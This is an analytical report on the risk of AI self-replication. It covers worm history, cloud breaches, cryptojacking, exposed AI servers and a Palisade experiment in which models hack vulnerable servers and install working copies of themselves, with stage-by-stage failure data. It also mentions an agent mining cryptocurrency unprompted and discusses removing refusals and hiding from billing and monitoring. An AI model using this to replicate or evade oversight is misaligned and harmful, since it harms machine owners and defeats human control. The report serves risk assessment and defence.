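WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in about seven hours, with the number doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, until a researcher registered a web address that worked as an off switch. The worm checked whether that address existed and encrypted nothing if it did. NotPetya first reached its victims through Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks and permanently scrambled their data. By one rough estimate, it infected about 670,000 computers.

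NotPetya could still infect machines that had Microsoft's fix. The worm collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole office.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure is better supported because it rests mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at companies the worm hit and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among firms that depended on them. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti had to scale up an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals, and they say they have little confidence in the result.

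### The case that exploits are the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment because it suddenly gave everyone one ingredient of a destructive worm and changed little else. Their list of major worms has no entries between 2009 and the leak, then two within eleven weeks after it. They call the missing ingredient an "elite exploit", meaning one that runs the attacker's code remotely, needs no action by the user, gives at least administrator powers and works on more than 10 million systems.

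In February 2017 researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread itself, so its makers had most of the worm before the leak of an NSA exploit gave them a way to spread it. The parts they already had were also cheap. Criminals now sell comparable file-encrypting programs for about $1,000.

The table gives the authors' estimates of the chance that each kind of attacker could do each part of the work within a year. The second column assumes the attacker already has the exploit.

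| Attacker | Develop an elite exploit | Build the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 0% | 1% |
| Lone professional | 0.1% | 8% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

The exploit is the harder part of a worm for every attacker, but the rest is hard for lone hackers too. Anyone could get EternalBlue, yet only states used it to cause damage on this scale before most owners had installed the fix. Even the North Koreans made several mistakes in WannaCry's code. The median expert in the survey gave lone professionals a 0% chance of building the rest of the worm, though only four experts answered that round. If that estimate is right, an AI model that supplied only an exploit would not help lone professionals much. Halstead and Righetti reply that a model good enough to write such exploits could probably write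 the rest too.

They also concede that Russia could probably have made its own exploit. It may have used the leaked ones because they would soon be useless, while a secret exploit was worth saving for espionage. Either way, elite exploits were scarce enough for a major power to ration.

The argument applies only partly to a self-copying AI system. A destructive worm needs an exploit that works on millions of machines, though almost any computer will do as a target. A replicating model needs far fewer machines, but they must be able to run it, and it could use a different weakness on each one. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that change their methods after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies a worm that tailors its attack to each target and so does not need a single elite exploit.

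### When lone hackers could do it

One person could once build a large worm. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, and they attribute eight of those, some tentatively, to lone hackers. These worms infected between 75,000 and 50 million machines each. The largest, ILOVEYOU, took one person about two weeks to make. Halstead and Righetti think that each of the 2017 worms took at least a year of work and state-level skill.

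Most of the early worms spread by email and relied on people opening attachments. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and a regular schedule of fixes, which it said was a response to worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with current updates rose from 5% to 90%. Lone hackers then disappeared from the list. Halstead and Righetti conclude that better security had left them unable to create large worms.

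Motives may have changed as well. Many early worm authors seem to have wanted attention, while later criminals wanted money and had reason to stay quiet. The makers of Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The list is also rough, since it includes only worms with public claims of at least $800 million in damage, and many of those claims are unreliable.

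WannaCry provides cleaner evidence, because old and new software were exposed to the same worm, with the same motives behind it, on the same day. It infected mainly Windows 7 machines, and Microsoft said it knew of no infected Windows 10 users. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but the difference between the two versions is large. Hardening can apparently stop a worm even when the attacker has an exploit developed by a state.

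It worked in these cases because one company could change the software on hundreds of millions of personal computers, often without their owners doing anything. Servers, which many owners still update by hand, have benefited less.

### A forecast overtaken within months

Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to estimate how much AI could add to the risk. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. The organisers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

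Respondents considered two scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI had stopped improving. In the second, a study had found that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work and the best AI models, which anyone could download without safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage at about 12% in the first scenario and 41% in the second. The median superforecaster put it at 5% and 15%. Expected damage for the year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

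The increases are more useful than the totals. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests damage of around $1 billion a year. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could also change a median greatly.

The experts and superforecasters in the survey also forecast when AI would reach this level. The report gives the experts' median as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' as 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative", because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a few months after the survey closed.

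### What AI-found flaws cost

In early 2026, Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but still poor at exploiting them. Halstead and Righetti recount that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. When Anthropic asked the model to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The attempts cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per success, and the exploits worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed.

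In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits for the same Firefox flaws 181 times. The model had also found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

None of the exploits that Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest gave complete control of machines running FreeBSD, but too few computers run FreeBSD to pass the 10-million threshold. That threshold matters for a global worm, but for replication a flaw in software on a few thousand suitable servers would be enough. FreeBSD is a poor example of such software because accelerator servers mostly run Linux. These results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do with the same model.

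Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that an AI system found a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on servers using WordPress, the software behind many websites. The computing cost about $25, while the exploit was supposedly worth $500,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because $500,000 is a price for a finished exploit and $25 probably leaves out failed searches and the wages of the people involved. Even if the full cost were a hundred times higher, though, it would be $2,500, still far below $500,000.

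If finding flaws stays that cheap, broker prices will become a worse guide to how hard a system is to break into. The old prices reflected a shortage of skilled people, and an AI system that can find flaws itself doesn't need to hire them or buy from a broker.

### Who gains from cheaper discovery

Software makers have full access to their source code and can search it for flaws before release, when one repair protects every future user. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to start about six to twelve months after a better model arrives, as newly checked software replaces old versions. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by initially limiting Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations.

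How much defenders gain depends on whether they find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side's tools can find 80. If both sides find the same 80 and the program's makers fix them first, attackers will have no flaws left to use once owners install the fixes. If the two searches are independent, attackers will still find about 16 of the remaining 20. Similar models should tend to find similar flaws, which favours defenders, but different instructions and tools could lead them to search different parts of the code.

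The attackers' advantage comes from patch lag, the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and AI helps them turn that into an exploit faster. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently fixed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw 72 hours after its fix came out. Every flaw that a defender's AI finds also gives organisations that are already behind another fix to install.

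Halstead and Righetti conclude that better models will probably raise the risk for two weeks to three months after release, and that the longer-term effect is unclear. They assume that owners of widely used software install 90% of fixes within three months. That may be too optimistic for servers, because about a fifth of the instances in Qualys's data were still unfixed after 91 days.

New models also arrive every few months, so one risky period may begin before the last has ended. Defenders' head start may also last only a few months. If the roughly four-month lag of open-weight models also holds for exploit development, which it may not, these models would have matched Mythos Preview by about August 2026. Several survey respondents who were asked about a four-month head start doubted that it would be long enough.

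Cheaper discovery of flaws will probably benefit phones, browsers and large cloud services first, because their makers or operators can install fixes quickly. A research cluster that restarts twice a year would face more published flaws and faster attackers while keeping the same schedule. Cheaper discovery will probably make such a machine less safe for as long as its owner patches by hand, and its safety will depend more on isolation, outbound controls and monitoring.

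## Cloud breaches and hijacked computing power

Most people who break into cloud accounts use a stolen password, a customer's configuration mistake, or a published flaw that nobody has fixed. They rarely need a zero-day. Court cases, official inquiries and threat reports describe many of these intrusions, and they give some idea of how well an AI system would do at taking over other people's machines and keeping control of them.

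### Capital One, Microsoft and Snowflake

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole the personal details of about 98 million Americans from Capital One, a US bank that kept them on Amazon's cloud. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), an appeals court's opinion on her sentence, she scanned millions of internet addresses on that cloud for weaknesses, obtained login keys from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30. The Justice Department's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* describes her targets as misconfigured accounts, so the fault lay with Amazon's customers. The OCC (2020), a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud.

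Thompson also used the stolen keys to start new servers inside her victims' accounts and mine cryptocurrency at their expense. An intruder with a powerful enough key therefore doesn't have to find a machine with the right hardware, because the cloud company will supply one on request. Cloud companies do limit how many accelerators an account can start, and the limit is often zero for customers who have never asked for any, so the most useful keys for a replicating model would belong to customers who already do AI work.

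Thompson deleted the traces of her mining from the victims' logs. The victims' bills rose steeply, but according to the court, her boasting led to her arrest. In June 2019 she sent messages about the thefts to a security professional, who told Capital One.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 was the provider's failure. A signing key is a secret that a provider uses to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone who has it can forge a login. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that a hacking group linked to China had used the stolen key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The key dated from 2016 and should have opened only consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing such keys that year after a manual replacement caused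 a major outage. A second mistake, in the software that checks tokens, let the consumer key open business accounts too. With the key and this flaw, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

Isolation between customers had failed, so this group needed only one key, whereas Thompson had needed a separate mistake by each victim. The US State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and had not settled on one when the Board reported.

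Once Microsoft understood the problem, it could fix it for everyone. By 27 June, 11 days after the State Department contacted it, Microsoft had cancelled the key and the logins derived from it. The group had been inside some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Board describes access to email, not servers, so the case gives no direct evidence about computing power. A similar failure in the software that starts and separates virtual servers would be much more useful to a replicating model.

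In 2024, Connor Moucka and others used stolen logins to get into the accounts of at least 165 customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data. The thefts required neither a wrong setting like Capital One's nor a secret belonging to Snowflake. The Justice Department's press release, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, describes the thefts but does not name the provider, which Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as Snowflake.

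Most of the passwords came from "infostealers", malicious programs that copy saved passwords from the computers they infect. The infected computers did not belong to Snowflake, and some of the thefts went back to 2020. According to TechTarget, Mandiant found that the accounts required no second login check and that many customers had kept the same password for as long as four years. About 80% of the accounts the attackers used had a password that was already known to have been exposed. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had breached Snowflake's own systems.

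The barriers between Snowflake's customers apparently held, but this did little to limit the damage because the attackers could log in to one account after another in the same way. An AI system could do the same with even less effort. The customers had chosen bad passwords and kept them, but Snowflake had also let them log in without multi-factor authentication. It now requires this, which protects even customers who would never have turned it on.

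### How often the customer's side fails

Two of these three breaches involved failures on the customers' side and one involved a failure of isolation between customers, but famous cases are a poor sample. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes more broadly how intruders got into customers' systems on Google's cloud in 2025.

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
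|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Mistakes in the settings | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed control panels and interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Flaws in software the customer installed | 2.9% | 44.5% |

All four are failures on the customer's side. Google adds that the attacks on software did not breach its own core infrastructure. The company benefits from that conclusion, and it chose which incidents to count.

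The sample may also be very small. Google gives no counts, but its percentages would fit as few as 34 incidents in the first half of the year and 81 in the second. In that case, incidents involving software flaws would have risen from one to 36. Much of that rise could come from two flaws that Google singles out, one in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and one in XWiki, a program for shared documents. Google also suggests that its stricter default settings have made weak passwords harder to exploit and pushed attackers towards software. But the number of attacks through weak passwords may have stayed the same or even risen, with their share falling only because the total grew.

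Mandiant's cases from the same six months show a very different pattern. They cover all the major clouds, along with online services such as email and customer databases. Intruders got in by misusing someone's identity in 83% of these cases and through software flaws in only 2%. The most likely explanation is that the two samples contain different crimes. Companies call in Mandiant mostly after a data theft, which was the aim in 73% of its cases, and a thief who wants a customer database can often log in to it. Google's figures include many attacks on rented servers, where miners are common. An AI system looking for somewhere to run needs a server, so Google's figures are probably the better guide to how it would get in.

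Neither set of figures has a category for failures to isolate customers from one another. Such failures are probably rare, but the public record of them is incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers don't need to act.

If isolation between customers usually holds, an AI system that gets into one customer's account can use only what that customer rents, and it needs a separate way into each other account. That would slow down a chain of copies but not stop it, because so many customers make the same mistakes. A stolen key can also stay useful for a long time. Mandiant suspects that the key used in one case from late 2025 first leaked in 2022, in a breach at a password management company.

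### How fast miners arrive and how long they stay

Mining a cryptocurrency means doing calculations for its network in return for new coins. When criminals do it on other people's machines, they keep the coins and the owners pay for the hardware and electricity. This theft is the closest precedent for an AI system seeking computing power, because the intruder wants the machine, not the data on it. An experimental AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba has mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

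In 2021 Google examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud and found that intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of them. Nobody has published an equally clear figure for 2025 or 2026. Mandiant's report classifies 5% of cases as hijacked resources, but its examples are of criminals using a victim's services to send or host fraudulent messages. Few companies would hire Mandiant to remove mining software, so its cases would not show how common mining is.

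Miners find exposed machines quickly. In Google's 2021 sample, intruders compromised 40% of the machines within eight hours of their going online, and the fastest compromise took half an hour. Miners now exploit new flaws almost as quickly. Google Cloud saw them on customers' machines about 48 hours after the React flaw became public in December 2025. Patching is usually slower. In Qualys's data, about two thirds of affected instances are still vulnerable seven days after CISA lists a flaw. Google now advises customers to block attacks on a new flaw within 24 hours and install the full fix within 72, which is much faster than most organisations have managed.

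An intruder with a stolen key doesn't need to wait for a new flaw. Amazon described a campaign in late 2025 in which intruders had miners running within ten minutes of entering a customer's account. In another case from that year, attackers used a language model to help collect credentials and went from one developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud account in less than 72 hours. Someone with that much control can start servers, as Thompson did.

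None of these reports gives a typical figure for how long miners last. Most of the long intrusions on record were by spies, such as a group linked to Iran that kept its access to one victim for more than two years. Spies need little processing power to steal documents, but a miner uses the processor heavily all day, as would a busy language model.

Security tools can readily recognize mining programs, which also usually have to keep in contact with a "pool", a service that divides work and rewards among many miners. A language model would not have these disadvantages, and the software for running one is the same whether an owner or an intruder installed it. That software would look very strange on a web server, but on a cluster where twenty researchers run models every day, an administrator might mistake it for somebody's experiment.

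### Supercomputers and AI clusters

The strongest evidence about scientific and AI hardware comes from two sets of attacks. In May 2020 the operators of about a dozen supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took them offline after discovering intruders. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that a group had used stolen logins to move between academic sites and mine the cryptocurrency Monero. On at least one system the miner ran only at night to avoid detection. Not every centre confirmed that it had found mining.

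Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one stolen login can lead to others, and people expect a research machine to be busy. Both would also help a replicating model. But once the operators of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, learned of the breach, they closed it to users for well over a week while staff replaced everyone's logins. Most of ARCHER's computing power came from ordinary processors, which suit Monero mining but would run a large language model very slowly.

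The ShadowRay attacks hit machines more like the ones a model needs. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI jobs across many computers, often ones with accelerators. Its job interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit work. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, since it had designed Ray for closed networks and told users to keep it there. Many users put it on the open internet anyway. There was no fix to install, so a fully updated machine could still be exposed, and the patching surveys would not have counted it as vulnerable.

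Oligo Security, which found the attacks, reported in March 2024 that they had been going on for about seven months and that intruders had taken over hundreds of clusters. Some of the mining programs ran on GPUs, so people with no special interest in AI had found and kept AI hardware because its owners had left it open.

In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the attackers used captured clusters to find and infect others. They limited their miners to about 60% of the processor's capacity so that owners would be less likely to notice, and they removed other criminals' miners. By the time of Oligo's report, the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000, though many of them may have lacked accelerators or already been protected by other means.

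ShadowRay weakens the argument that expensive machines are always well guarded, but doesn't refute it. Oligo had no way to count the clusters that were never exposed, and the captured ones may have been unusually neglected. Still, a replicating model would look for neglected clusters, and hundreds would be plenty for its first few copies.

### Stolen access to AI models

Some criminals steal the use of a model without breaking into the machine it runs on. AI companies and cloud providers sell access to their models through keys, and anyone with a customer's key can send requests at that customer's expense. The security company Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Another company, Permiso, deliberately exposed a key and recorded more than 75,000 requests in two days, most of them for sexual role-play.

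This matters for replication because an AI agent's harness, the program that issues its commands, can run on almost any cheap server and send requests to a model elsewhere. An agent with a supply of stolen keys could therefore copy its harness and instructions to a new machine without finding an accelerator or moving any weights. It could also use a much more capable model than it could run on stolen hardware.

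However, the agent would depend on the company that runs the model, which sees every request and can cancel the key. A customer who suddenly owes $46,000 a day will probably complain. Cancelling the key would stop every copy that shares it. An agent like this is easier to start than one with its own weights, but also much easier to shut down. Strictly speaking, it has not replicated, because the weights never left the provider's machines.

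### What 175,000 exposed AI servers can run

An agent could also use a model that someone has left open to the public. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days.

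Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of all the servers only once, and some of these may be machines already counted under another address, because home internet addresses often change. A core of about 23,000, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for about three quarters of all activity. A smaller group of 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%, so about 4,350 of them would be running at a typical moment.

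Anyone can ask questions of the model on an open Ollama server, so an agent could use one in place of a stolen key. To install a copy of itself, however, the agent would need to run its own programs on the machine, which normally requires a further weakness. About 48% of the servers advertised "tool calling", which lets a model trigger other programs. This makes them riskier, but it does not necessarily let an outsider choose which programs run.

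Most importantly, an open server may lack the hardware to run a large model. SentinelLABS published no breakdown of the servers' hardware, but it did report which models they were running, which gives some indirect evidence. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters and were on 26% of the servers, with models of 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion close behind. Of the model formats the researchers saw, 72% used 4 bits per parameter. A 14-billion-parameter model in that format takes about 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. Ollama can also run small models on a computer with no GPU, though slowly.

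The 27-billion-parameter model from the Palisade tests would need 13.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and the 122-billion-parameter one would need 61 GB. Many of these servers probably couldn't hold the smaller model, and very few could hold the larger one. But people don't always run the largest model that fits, so the survey gives only a minimum for each machine's memory. Some owners running a 7 GB model may have an 80 GB accelerator.

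In one classification, large cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers, and home or telecom networks hosted another 32%. A home computer is unlikely to have a data-centre accelerator, and it would also be harder to clean up because no cloud company can switch it off. About one server in six was on a network of unidentified type, so defenders might not know whom to contact.

### Where a language model differs from a miner

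Mining shows that outsiders can get large amounts of computing power within hours or days, often without much skill. How far this applies to AI depends mainly on how well the work divides into small pieces. A thousand weak machines can mine a thousand times as much as one, and losing one machine reduces the criminal's income by only a thousandth. A language model, however, needs enough memory in one place, or in several machines with a very fast connection. A thousand hijacked web servers with 4 GB of memory each have 4,000 GB in total, but over ordinary internet connections they would be nearly useless for running a five-trillion-parameter model.

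A miner is also much smaller than an AI model. It takes up a few megabytes and exchanges only small messages with its pool, while the smallest version of the 27-billion-parameter model is 13.5 GB, several thousand times larger. Outbound controls that let a miner through because it sends so little data might still detect or block a download of that size.

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines can also hide by limiting how much computing power they use or when they use it. Those behind ShadowRay left 40% of the processor free, and those who broke into European supercomputers could mine at night. An AI model could also pause its calculations, but its weights would still take up memory that the owner's jobs need, unless it removed them from memory during each pause and reloaded them afterward.

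When an intruder starts new machines in a customer's cloud account, the customer's work keeps running normally, so the bill is the main clue. The table uses a rental price of $3 an hour for each 80 GB accelerator and counts only the accelerators needed to hold the weights.

| Model | Accelerators | Extra cost per day | Extra cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 8 bits | 1 | $72 | $2,160 |
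| 122 billion parameters, 8 bits | 2 | $144 | $4,320 |
| 5 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 32 | $2,304 | $69,120 |

A start-up would probably notice an extra $2,160 at the end of the month. A company that spends $5 million a month on cloud services might not, because that is less than 0.05 per cent of its bill. The larger company would be more likely to notice $69,120 for accelerators that no team had requested. But bills often arrive monthly, so a copy could have a few weeks to make more copies before anyone sees the charges. Automatic spending alerts shorten that period, but only for customers who set them up and read them.

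Miners have run up large bills for their victims for years and gotten away with it. Sysdig estimated in 2022 that victims lost about $53 for every dollar the miners earned. By that estimate, a miner who made $1,000 would have cost someone $53,000, about as much as running the largest model in the table for 23 days. But many miners spread these costs over a lot of victims, which a large model could not do.

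Counting miners probably understates the access that an AI system might find useful, because many intruders who could have taken computing power never tried. Mining earns only $1 for every $53 of resources stolen, and someone who gets into a company's cloud account can often earn more by stealing data. Moucka and his partners, for example, received over $2.5 million in ransom payments.

An AI system would have to compete with cryptocurrency miners for the easiest machines. If miners reach a newly exposed server within hours, the processor may already be busy when a model arrives the next day, and the way in may be closed, since some miners shut out rivals. An owner who notices a miner may also clean the machine, which would remove the model too. Miners that use only ordinary processors would leave a server's accelerator free, but they would still draw attention to the server.

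## The Palisade Research replication experiment

The criminals who hijacked AI hardware carried out the attacks themselves. In May 2026, Palisade Research published the first experiment in which a language model broke into a machine, copied itself there and started the copy without human help. Earlier studies had tested only parts of this process.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could copy themselves. The researchers connected 32 open-weight models to the same harness and told each model to replicate itself in ten separate trials. The instructions included login details for a service that would provide a target, which was a separate compartment on the same physical server with its own 80 GB accelerator. The model then had to transfer its weights and harness, identify and install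 the missing software, and start a copy that answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models did this at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%. These results provide little evidence about server security, because the models already had permission to enter the target.

RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues, covers more of the replication process but scores each skill separately. Its 20 groups of tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing a customer identity check. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for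 11 of the groups. The best model's success rate on these rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy on a machine and keeping access to it.

A model can score well on separate skills and still usually fail at the whole process. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI similarly thought real-world success unlikely because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

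### Targets with one easy flaw each

Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying together. They built four web applications, each with one flaw from a different class: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. The model had to find the flaw itself, but its instructions included the target's address, and the target had accelerators that could run the copy.

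Each flaw was easy to exploit, and the targets had no web firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. Each application also held login details that gave administrator rights on the machine it ran on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose such details, so an intruder would usually need further steps to take over the machine.

The team ran the experiment more than 1,000 times, using 22 versions of the instructions. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests, even if it never attacked another machine.

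The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The researchers told the closed models, Claude and GPT, to install Qwen instead, because the Claude and GPT model files are not publicly available for transfer (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it installed a working copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much less capable than Opus.

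The table gives the results for the first target and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. "Full control" means administrator rights on the target machine.

| Model | Runs | Full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
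| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 45 (96%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 77 (91%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2–18% for Opus 4 and 65–90% for Opus 4.6. Some other comparisons are weaker. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 122-billion-parameter one, but their intervals overlap (22–47% and 10–33%) and the two models used different harnesses.

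Air and colleagues also point out that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in a third of runs. GPT-5.4 was much better at breaking in, but it had to install the 122-billion-parameter model, whose files take up about 119 GB, while the smaller Qwen model had to move only its own weights.

Refusals greatly lowered some models' replication rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a copy in only 15% of all runs. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. It replicated in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, but only 7% of all runs. For open-weight models, the rate excluding refusals is more relevant, because anyone with the weights can remove refusals through further training. The developer of a closed model can keep refusals in place, but in these tests they depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task.

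### Where the runs failed

Air and colleagues published counts for each stage, which show where attempts failed. The table covers the 47 runs in which the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model did not refuse. The last column gives the percentage of runs reaching the previous stage that also reached this one.

| Stage | Runs | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 47 | – |
| Found the web application | 45 | 96% |
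| Obtained login details | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in to the machine | 31 | 91% |
| Gained full control | 30 | 97% |
| Launched a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model files | 12 | 80% |
| Put the weights on the target | 9 | 75% |
| Started the model | 9 | 100% |
| Copy answered requests | 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the shares gives the overall success rate:

0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1.00 × 1.00 ≈ 0.19

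The first four factors describe the break-in and multiply to 64%, so the model would have succeeded in 64% of runs if it had copied itself perfectly after each successful break-in. The remaining factors describe the copying and multiply to 30%, which would have been the success rate if the model had broken in every time but copied no better.

The larger model failed most often at the handoff between breaking in and copying. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers had the first agent break in and then launch a second one, starting fresh, to do the copying. Half the time, the larger model's first agent gained full control but the second never started. The 27-billion-parameter model managed this handoff in 27 of 28 runs. With that handoff rate and no other change, the larger model would have succeeded about 37% of the time.

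Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to transfers running out of time or agents running out of room for text, not to a lack of ability. They did not tune the harness for any particular model or train any model for the task, so the results may understate what a determined person could get from the same models.

### Better at copying, no better at breaking in

The Claude results show the same division more sharply. Both models in this table started 36 runs without refusing.

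| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control | 36 | 35 |
| Found the model files | 35 | 35 |
| Put the weights on the target | 8 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 29 |

Opus 4 took full control of the target every time but rarely moved the 119 GB of weights there and got them running. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, so its improvement in replication came entirely from the later steps. The GPT models followed the same pattern. GPT-5 gained full control in 96% of runs but never produced a copy, while GPT-5.4 gained it in 94% and produced a copy in a third. This fits AISI's finding that in 2025 models were weakest at setting up on a machine. The Qwen models are a partial exception, because the newer of two versions with 35 billion parameters was also better at breaking in, gaining full control in 81% of runs compared with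 36% for the older one.

The targets were too easy to show how much the closed models had improved at hacking, since Opus 4 already had a perfect score on that part. Against a well-maintained server, the break-in could easily determine whether the replication succeeds. The results apply best to neglected machines, such as the AI clusters in the ShadowRay attacks.

In 2025, a model's lack of skill could still keep it from replicating on a neglected server. Opus 4 could get in but failed to leave a working copy of itself 34 times out of 36. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 runs and failed to leave a working copy in only 6 of them. The owner of a server with an easily exploited flaw can therefore no longer count on a model to fail after it gets in, and needs defences that stop it from replicating at that stage.

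The experiment did not test access rules, outbound controls or monitoring. Nothing stopped an intruder on these machines from installing software, receiving 119 GB of files and occupying the accelerators. If those defences together stopped 90% of the copies that would otherwise have worked, a figure chosen only for illustration, the success rate of Opus 4.6 would fall from 81% to about 8%. That is close to the rate for Opus 4 without these defences.

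Access rules may be the simplest of these. The 122-billion-parameter model gained full control in 30 of the 31 runs in which it logged in to the machine, because the login had administrator rights. If the login had only been able to run the web application, the model would have had to get past another barrier before it could install anything.

Outbound controls are harder to apply to AI hardware. In most successful runs the agent copied the weights from the attacking machine, but in some it noticed that they were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, though nobody had suggested it. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. An office server has no reason to download language models from that site, but researchers do so routinely, so the owner of an AI cluster can't simply block it. The owner could instead allow model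 downloads only from an internal store of approved models.

Monitoring has a similar problem. Air and colleagues list several signs of replication that a defender could look for, including network scanning, large file transfers, unusual accelerator use and new model-serving software. All of these except network scanning are routine on a machine that runs AI models. The agents also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so an alarm for one method would miss the others.

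### Later copies and a chain across four countries

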